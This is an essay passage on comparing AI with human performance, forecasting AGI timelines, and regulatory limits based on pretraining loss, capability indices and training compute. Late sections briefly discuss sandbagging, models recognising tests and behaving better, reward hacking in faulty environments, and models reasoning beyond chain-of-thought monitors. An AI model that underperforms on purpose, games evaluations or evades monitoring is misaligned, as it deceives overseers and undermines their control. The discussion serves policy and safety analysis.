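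Asking people directly avoids these problems, but their estimates may again be wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was put. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what was measured, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. AI has probably gone from slowing experienced developers down to speeding them up, but we can't tell by how much from the trials or the survey.

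The trials also measured only augmentation. Tasks in the first trial took about two hours on average, well within the 50% time horizon of later models, so a new trial could include AI working alone and measure what the developer adds.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

People who are good at a task do not always get the most out of AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used data on 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI. Their method is in the same family as the ECI formula, but it estimates two separate abilities for each person, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI.

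If AI gave everyone the same boost, people's ability with AI (κ) would carry no information beyond their ability alone (θ). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that treating the two as separate abilities improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 50.9, about five times the standard error. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think, predicted how well people did with AI but not alone.

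People who gained more from AI on the questions it could solve also tended to gain more on the ones it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80. This suggests that they were not merely copying the AI's answers, since copying would have helped only on the questions it could solve.

Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 23. They call this synergy, but it is augmentation by the definitions used here because they compare the results with those of people working alone. The people who were weakest alone gained the most, although the strongest still had the best results. An employer who tests applicants without AI may therefore choose different people from one who tests them with it.

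### Comparative advantage

A team can produce more than the AI alone even when the AI dominates the human. Suppose that in one hour an AI can do 10 analyses or 10 reviews, while a person can do 1 analysis or 5 reviews. Each finished report needs one analysis and one review. The AI alone finishes 5 reports an hour. The person needs 60 minutes for an analysis and 12 for a review, so they finish about 0.83 reports an hour. If each does both tasks for their own reports, together they finish about 5.83 an hour.

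Now suppose the person does only reviews and finishes 5 an hour. The AI can do 7.5 analyses and the remaining 2.5 reviews, so together they finish 7.5 reports. The AI is faster at both tasks, but the person has what economists call a comparative advantage in reviews. To do one review, the person gives up a fifth of an analysis, while the AI gives up a whole one.

This doesn't conflict with the negative averages for synergy. Most of those experiments measured how well a team did a given task, while comparative advantage is about how much work the team gets done. The example assumes that the person reviews as well as the AI. If the person misses errors that the AI would have caught, the extra reports may not be worth having.

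Handing work over also takes time. The AI can do a review in 6 minutes, so if passing an analysis to the person and checking the result takes the AI longer than that, it should do the review itself. If customers want only 5 reports an hour, the AI can supply them all and the person adds nothing.

The gain from dividing the tasks also disappears if the person is equally far behind at both. Someone who could do 1 analysis or 1 review an hour would raise the total from 5 reports to 5.5, however the two divided the work.

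The result matters least for a person's wages when AI is cheap to copy. The person's 5 reviews save the AI half an hour, so an employer who can rent as much AI as they like for $2 an hour would pay no more than $1 for them. Comparative advantage means the person still has something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee them a wage they can live on.

### Teams as the standard unit of evaluation

Since most people use AI as an assistant, some researchers want tests to routinely measure human-AI teams. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that the field may be optimising for the wrong thing by concentrating on benchmark scores for AI alone. *ChatBench* (2025) supports them. It turned 396 questions from the MMLU benchmark into conversations between people and two language models, and found that a model's accuracy when working alone did not predict how accurate people were when using it.

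The main objection to testing teams is practical. *ChatBench* needed 7,336 conversations to test two models, and companies often replace their models before such a study comes out. Simulated users would be cheaper, but Bean and colleagues found that they did better than real people and that their results matched real people's only weakly. Results also depend on who takes part. In *AutoAnalysis*, for example, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

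A team's score can also mislead if nobody has tested the AI alone. Doctors scored 85% with the customised GPT-4, up from 75% unaided, but the AI alone scored 87% or 90%, which makes the result look much less like a success for teamwork. Vaccaro and colleagues want experimenters to report all three scores. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro gives similar advice to companies, because companies tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work.

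That proposal is better than replacing one standard unit with another, though not every use needs all three tests. Software that will run overnight without supervision needs a test of the AI alone, while an assistant for patients needs a test with patients. For dangerous uses, safety policies often focus on "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what a person could do without it, and testing the AI alone can fail to measure this.

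In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people owe most of their power to technology rather than biology, so we should compare AI with people who have tools, including AI tools, instead of with unaided people. This is plainly right for many practical questions. For example, someone choosing between a lawyer and an AI wants to know how well the lawyer does with access to a library.

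But the answer depends on which tools people get. Kahn reports a test of legal research in which lawyers could use digital search tools but not AI. They scored 69%, while four AI products scored between 74% and 78%. If the lawyers had used one of those products, the test would have measured synergy, and the experiments on doctors suggest that the lawyers might not have scored higher than the product alone.

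Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is most useful for asking whether AI would give an attacker an advantage over everyone else, since defenders can use AI too. It is less useful to an employer deciding whether to keep a person on the team. If the person scores 85% with the AI and the AI scores 90% alone, the person's ability to use tools is no reason to keep them involved. A better reason would be that they catch rare but serious errors, which an average score can hide.

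## Forecasting when AI will surpass humans

A forecast that AI will surpass people by a certain year needs the same details as a claim that it already has. When forecasters leave those details unspecified, a small change in wording can move the answer by decades.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), and when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which they called "full automation of labor". For both milestones, they asked respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge feasibility rather than adoption by employers. The combined forecasts gave HLMI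 a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and gave full automation the same chances by 2037 and 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which beats people at every task, should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet the forecasts put it 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in 2022.

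Grace and colleagues don't know why forecasts for HLMI and for the automation of all occupations differ. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last automated. That exercise may explain part of the gap, since someone who has just thought of such a job is less likely to overlook it.

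The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive by certain years. The first group's 50% date was 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's was 2057, 34 years away.

These dates are now mainly of historical interest. The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the models of 2026 are far stronger than any the respondents had seen.

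### Newer definitions

More recent questions specify the comparison in more detail. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it exists.

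The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI had arrived. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' overall chance reaches 50% later, around 2057, because it includes the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Since 62.5% of 80% is 50%, the overall chance reaches 50% when the chance assuming agreement reaches 62.5%. That is about halfway between the experts' estimates of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

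Another survey used a stricter definition but got a much earlier date. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. A stricter definition should give a later date, so wording can't explain the difference. It more likely comes from who took the survey. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, and people who choose to take its survey probably expect faster progress than most experts do.

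The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term AGI in its own work and instead forecasts when narrower milestones will be reached. Its latest update describes one of these, the "Automated Coder", as an AI so useful that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would keep AI for coding and let its software engineers go. This definition compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI. A company could pass that point and still keep its engineers, because the two together might do better than either alone.

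The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the later milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also replace all the human researchers at an AI company. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The table compares five of these definitions:

| Milestone | Work covered | Human comparator | Cost or computing limit | Who decides |
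|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | "Human workers" | Cheaper than people | Not stated |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | "Human workers" | Cheaper than people | Not stated |
| AGI (2026 panel) | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times the cost of human labour | Majority of the panel |
| Automated Coder | All coding at the leading AI company | The company's engineers without AI | 5% of the company's computing power | The company, in a hypothetical choice |
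| TED-AI | 95% of remote jobs in the US | Top human experts | Half of US computing power for AI, for any tenth of those jobs | Not stated |

The first two definitions don't say whether "human workers" means typical workers or the best ones. They also refer to "machines", so a different specialised machine for each task would satisfy them, whereas the 2026 panel's definition requires a single system. AI Impacts lists another ambiguity, whether the AI has to exist. HLMI only has to be feasible, while the panel's AGI has to be on sale.

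None of the five definitions specifies how reliably the AI must succeed. The panel's definition, which requires 90% of tasks, also doesn't specify whether the other 10% can include essential ones. If a system can do nine of an accountant's ten tasks but not the one that makes the accounts legally valid, it meets the panel's definition for that occupation but can't replace the accountant.

The group's last milestone, artificial superintelligence (ASI), is even harder to pin down. The gap between an ASI and the best humans has to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The group measures a similar gap for AI researchers in standard deviations. If this gap is measured the same way, an ASI has to be three times as far above the median as the best person. If the best person is one in a thousand, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the ASI has to be 9.3 above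 it. On a normal curve, about one person in 10^20 would be that good. Nobody can check such a claim against real people, so it depends entirely on the assumed curve's shape.

Questions about a published measurement are much easier to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Experts had also given a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, which required 2.4 doublings when the survey opened but only 1.4 after METR's result. The question is precise partly because it covers only METR's software tasks, and an eight-hour horizon on those tasks would be weak evidence of how AI compares with accountants.

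### How fast AI is improving

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend need to know how fast AI is improving, and the main measures disagree. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. During the same period, OpenAI's progress almost stopped on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text before later training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, though they came out almost three years apart.

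In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the pretraining loss of its models released since 2022. The loss, reported as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss did not reflect the progress of 2024 because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Much of reasoning models' ability comes from that stage. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI would have seemed to make no progress in 2024, even though its models' ECI scores were rising faster than ever before.

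OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the sevenfold increase mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and only to a smaller extent to automation, so the increase is not clear evidence that AI has started to improve itself. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), reaches a similar conclusion from public information in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the results of two years of research then arrived all at once. If this is right, the slow years before 2026 partly explain why the later pace looks so extreme, and there is no reason to expect another sevenfold increase.

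The rate also depends on whose models we look at. METR investigated Anthropic and found that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), the researchers estimate that using AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

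The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models alone, and Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once, so Anthropic may have started training reasoning models on a large scale later. On this view, Anthropic's doubling was not a second doubling for the whole industry.

Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated also depends on the tasks measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures. It found acceleration on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on. The other three measures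 consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

Extrapolations of METR's chart may overestimate AI's progress on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. In that data, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

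Some of the apparent acceleration may also be noise. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is a large part of why progress seemed to speed up, but Lee notes that its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings.

### Why order can't show an explosion

Even perfect measurements would leave a problem. Most scales of ability are only reliable about order, meaning which of two systems is better. Any rescaling that keeps the order is then as good as the original, but it can change the apparent speed of progress completely. Suppose the best AI's score rises by 10 points every year:

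| Year | Score | 2^(score/10) | Square root of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 16 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 50 | 32 | 7.1 |

All three columns of scores rank the five systems in the same order. Progress is steady in the first column, explosive in the second and slowing in the third. Someone who knows only the order has no reason to prefer one of these descriptions over the others.

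How fast time horizons appear to grow depends on the scale used. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds, Claude Opus 4.5 about 4.9 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12 hours. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more hours than all earlier progress combined, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with 9.2 between GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.5. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the horizon, so its "steady progress" means a constant doubling time, which appears as an ever-steeper curve on a chart of hours.

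Pretraining loss has a similar problem, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows the lowest possible loss, or floor. OpenAI accepts that smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence close to this floor. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. If the floor is 0.6, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss (0.08 out of 0.39), but an equal step from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of it (0.08 out of 0.16). If the floor were zero, the two steps would remove 8% and 11%.

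A smooth rescaling cannot remove a sudden change of speed. It stretches the scale by almost the same factor just before and just after the change, so a sudden sevenfold speedup remains sevenfold on the new scale. Removing the jump would require a kink in the scale exactly at the level where the jump occurs, for example because testers switched to a different kind of task there. Loss and the ECI jump in different years, one in 2026 and the other in 2024, so they are not smooth rescalings of each other.

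Ranking systems from less to more able can't show that ability is growing ever faster, which is one sense of "intelligence explosion". Grace and colleagues asked whether AI that does nearly all research could, within five years, make technological progress more than ten times as fast. The median answer was an even chance. But "ten times as fast" needs a unit, which could be new drugs per year or economic growth, and the same event might reach a tenfold increase on only one of these measures.

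We can make some claims about the speed of progress without a unit of ability. Suppose AI reaches a level by the end of 2027 that human researchers alone, starting from the same point in January 2027, would have reached only at the end of 2030. Progress that would have taken four years without AI then took one, however we rescale ability. But nobody can observe what would have happened without AI.

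### Starting from the consequence

Most people who ask when AI will surpass humans care about some consequence of it. A forecaster can start with that consequence and work backwards to the abilities it requires. For example, a forecaster might ask whether, by January 2030, AI will be able to run a leading AI company's research without human researchers.

The work needs at least three abilities: writing code, choosing which experiments to run, and noticing when a result is wrong. For coding, we can start from a published forecast by one of the AI Futures Project's three forecasters, who gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, after lowering the model's 70%. Like all the group's forecasts, this one assumes that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that, for example, no government slows it down.

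The evidence on the other two abilities is more limited. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved many times. Each further 1% increase in speed takes people about $2,500 worth of work. METR calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and human researchers would achieve equal improvements. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, so people were a better investment than any of the models on budgets above $3,300.

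Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made gains worth mentioning, of about 1% and 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random noise, and treating noise as a real gain is the kind of mistake a researcher has to catch. But the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which the newer Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing research directions, on tasks with checkable answers. We guess 50% for choosing experiments and 40% for catching mistakes, though another forecaster could reasonably change either number by 20 points.

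The three dates should be positively correlated, because more computing power or better training methods would probably bring all three forward. This correlation is different from the one between benchmarks, which compares existing models. The AI Futures Project similarly assumes in its model that coding and the choice of research directions improve at correlated rates.

Research without people needs all three abilities, but other assumptions are reasonable. People might keep checking the results, in which case AI needs only the first two. Or AI might make up for poor choices by running huge numbers of experiments, in which case it needs only coding and checking. With a normal model for the dates, the chances are:

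| What AI needs by January 2030 | Independent dates | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three abilities | 12% | 24% | 40% |
| Coding and choosing experiments | 30% | 38% | 50% |
| Coding and catching mistakes | 24% | 32% | 40% |
| Any one of the three | 88% | 76% | 60% |

A fair report of this forecast would be "about 24%, or 12% to 50% under other reasonable assumptions". The correlation between the dates matters as much as the rule. If all three abilities are necessary, the chance is more than three times as high when the dates are fully correlated as when they are independent.

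The last row would apply to a danger that needs only one ability, but not to research. A higher correlation lowers the chance of such a danger because AI gets fewer separate opportunities to succeed. A forecaster who assumes the abilities are independent will therefore underestimate AI's chance of doing jobs that need many abilities, and overestimate the chance of dangers that need only one.

The procedure also shows which information would help most. If the chance of catching mistakes by 2030 rose from 40% to 60%, the forecast with independent dates would rise from 12% to 18%. That increase wouldn't affect the forecast if people kept checking the results.

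### The case for a single index

One way to forecast with fewer guesses is to extrapolate a single number. The AI Futures Project does this with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Its simplest model assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimates that the uplift is now 2, that the doubling time is five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings and therefore about 21 months.

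One advantage of such a model is that its forecast changes little if the estimate of the uplift required for an Automated Coder is wrong. If the required uplift is 32, the wait is 25 months. The estimate of current uplift affects the forecast more. The group cites a range of 1.04 to 1.2 from METR's trial with developers, though METR considers those figures too low. The wait is 33 months if the current uplift is 1.2 and 44 months if it is 1.04.

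The group also made forecasts from time horizons and from the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less so than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

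Simple extrapolation has a respectable record. The combined forecast in the group's 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks, although it underestimated revenue. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg extrapolated computing power and predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. Their prediction seems much more plausible now than it did to most of their contemporaries. But Hans Moravec used a similar method in 1988 and initially predicted human-level AI for 2010.

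Lists of abilities that AI lacks have often gone out of date quickly. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, gives the example of Winograd schemas, questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". In a 2016 contest, the best programs barely beat chance, but by 2019 AI had reached 90%. A forecaster who listed the abilities AI would need to surpass humans in 2016 would probably have named this one as a long-term obstacle, and the general trend in computing power would have been a better guide.

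Even with a single index, forecasters need to know which value corresponds to the milestone, and that can be hard to determine. The AI Futures Project now gives time horizons less weight than uplift because it isn't clear which horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours and doubles every four months. After four years it would be about 49,000 hours, or 25 working years. The horizon stays finite however long exponential growth continues, so this trend would never produce an AI that beats people at tasks of every length. The group thinks such an AI will eventually exist, so it expects growth to become faster than exponential.

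A single index is probably better for forecasting the next year or two, because its forecasts are easy to check and the abilities it covers have mostly risen together. Forecasting each ability separately becomes more useful when the consequence depends on something the index barely measures. In the research example, a company can use the index to forecast a date for coding, but not to predict whether AI will also notice that its best result was noise.

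## Rules and limits that depend on measured capability

A single index can also serve as a limit. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. The logarithm of a model's perplexity is its pretraining loss. No company would go past the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. One milestone OpenAI suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

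The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A limit of 0.70 would rule out models with a lower loss. OpenAI measures the loss on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, typically gave the right token a probability of 37% (a loss of about 0.99). GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the model with which OpenAI began to get major results in mathematics gave it 47% (0.76).

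Only ten percentage points of loss separate an early chatbot from a model that does original mathematics, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, and warns that developers may not be testing for them yet. This is a good reason to want a limit on loss, because separate tests for hacking, biology and so on can detect only the dangers someone has thought of, and the limit would also apply to the rest.

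The limit could matter soon. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports a loss of 0.732 for an OpenAI model that was still unreleased in November. If the loss keeps falling at this year's rate of about 0.156 a year, OpenAI will reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model and 0.68 after about four months.

Pachocki concedes that limits based on loss have four weaknesses. Companies use different test texts and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It also doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining, especially in chain-of-thought reasoning. Finally, nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. Small reductions near that floor bring large gains, so later limits would have to be closer together than earlier ones.

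### A limit that stops the weaker model

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with Anthropic's own loss figures and an argument that builds on the third weakness. The argument uses four OpenAI models, and 机器之心 gives their numbers below. The index is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
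| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and admitted o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Any loss limit that stops o3 would also stop GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 has the lower loss. A limit of 140 on the index would have stopped o1 and o3 and admitted the other two models. Epoch AI's public version of the index gives similar values for the reasoning models, 142.67 for o1 and 147.06 for o3, so their high scores are not due to Anthropic's version.

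Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their index scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The drop in loss that accompanies a given rise in the index also varies. The index rose by 4.7 points from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but the loss fell by 0.002 in the first case and 0.011 in the second. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own data and units for loss, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

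Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a rough lower bound on what it can do, but no upper bound. If so, a low loss can be a reason to stop a model, but a high loss is never a reason to consider one safe.

Pachocki could answer that stopping GPT-4.5 first was right. GPT-4.5 never received the training in step-by-step reasoning that o1 and o3 did, and it might have overtaken them if it had. OpenAI describes later training as drawing out abilities a model already has, so a limit on loss restricts a model's potential abilities. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't justify allowing o3. People who worry about what finished models can do need a measure that includes the later training.

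### Gaming and shifted incentives

Kaplan also argues that companies could easily manipulate the loss. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer could make technical choices that worsen the reported loss without harming the finished product. A company could look weak on an index of finished abilities only by selling a worse product or lying to the testers.

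That argument is less convincing for internal models, which have no customers. A company could test such a model in a weak setup and use it in a strong one. On ARC-AGI-3, changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by almost 36 points. The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". An index limit therefore needs a stated setup, and testers need access to the model the developers actually use.

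Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and more reinforcement learning. This could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and some of its recent incidents involved faulty environments. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds Anthropic's point that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, so progress might jump as soon as the limit rose.

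As evidence, Kaplan cites automated audits of four models that went through later training together. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and the strongest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than usual. The comparison also varies the base model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it gives some support to the claim that stronger base models are easier to align but provides little evidence about how much harm extra reinforcement learning would do.

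OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects AI monitors to improve along with the models they watch. Neither company has shown which risk grows faster.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding an index of finished abilities, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to that of employees. Companies would also wait some days after training a new leading model before using it for AI research. Estimating the speedup may be the hardest part. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the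 abilities relevant to such research are becoming harder to measure.

### What a single number still offers

A company can measure a model's loss before reinforcement learning begins, and so before it has a finished model that might cause harm or speed up research. It can only compute an index of the finished model's abilities later. Unlike most benchmarks, loss also has no maximum score that models can reach.

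A limit based on a single number is easy to write into an agreement, and everyone can see whether a company has exceeded it. If the agreement uses several measures, a company that exceeds one limit but not another can argue about which matters more.

Outsiders can also check a loss if they have access to the model and an agreed test text. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft did something close to this when it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with permission, and found a loss of 0.819. The two companies' numbers are directly comparable because their models split text into tokens the same way.

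If companies' models split text into tokens differently, the companies can compare loss per byte instead of loss per token. Suppose one model splits a 100-byte passage into 25 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 20 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 20, or 0.2 per byte, so they predict the passage equally well even though the second has a higher loss per token. This comparison works only if both models are tested on the same text and neither has trained on it.

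### Limits on computing power

Many laws rely on a cruder measure than loss, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's 2024 AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model can qualify by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

That definition compares a model only with other AI models, so a model could be worse than humans at most tasks and still qualify. The standard also rises as AI improves. A model that is among the best this year may no longer match the best in two years, although it will be just as able to cause harm.

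The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions. The developer of such a model can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

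Regulators like to use training computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. But it predicts ability only if bigger training runs are the main way to improve models. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this assumption was already weakening, because companies were improving their models by having them reason for longer when answering.

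Better training methods further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay among the leaders without ever exceeding that number in one training run. Total computing power would still matter, because running experiments and producing training data take a lot of it.

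Suppose the computation needed for an ability falls to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the EU's threshold. Since June, Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10²⁵. That would cover more models now, but a fixed number would become outdated again. The EU's design is more adaptable because its threshold only creates a presumption, and officials can add a smaller model that turns out to be powerful.

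### Rules that compare AI with people

A week after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits based directly on how AI compares with people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as wanting limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow.

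The effect of a rule that ties the limit on AI to human ability depends heavily on which people are used for comparison and what tools they have. If human ability includes what people can do with AI, every better AI model makes people more capable and so raises the limit, and the rule might never stop anything. If the comparison is with unaided people, the leading models are already far ahead in some areas, including mathematics, and the dispute is then about how much each area should count.

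Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the main measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But perplexity ranks models against each other and doesn't show how far ahead of people they are. A human score on the same test wouldn't show this gap reliably, because a programmer can write excellent code and still be poor at guessing the next token in someone else's. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

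The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would make criminal law depend on how AI compares with people. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* instead describes AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

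The same AI system could be illegal under the first wording and legal under the second. Suppose a system is better than people in four of ten domains, equal to them in three and worse in three. It matches or exceeds people in seven domains, which is arguably a broad range, but it exceeds them in only four, which is not most. Developers would need to know which wording applied, because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

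Neither wording specifies which humans to use for comparison. A court could use GPT-4's bar exam score to reach either verdict about "human performance" in law, depending on whether it compared the model with everyone who took the exam or only those who passed. The wordings also don't specify how to divide cognition into domains, and the division can change whether an AI system is ahead in most of them.

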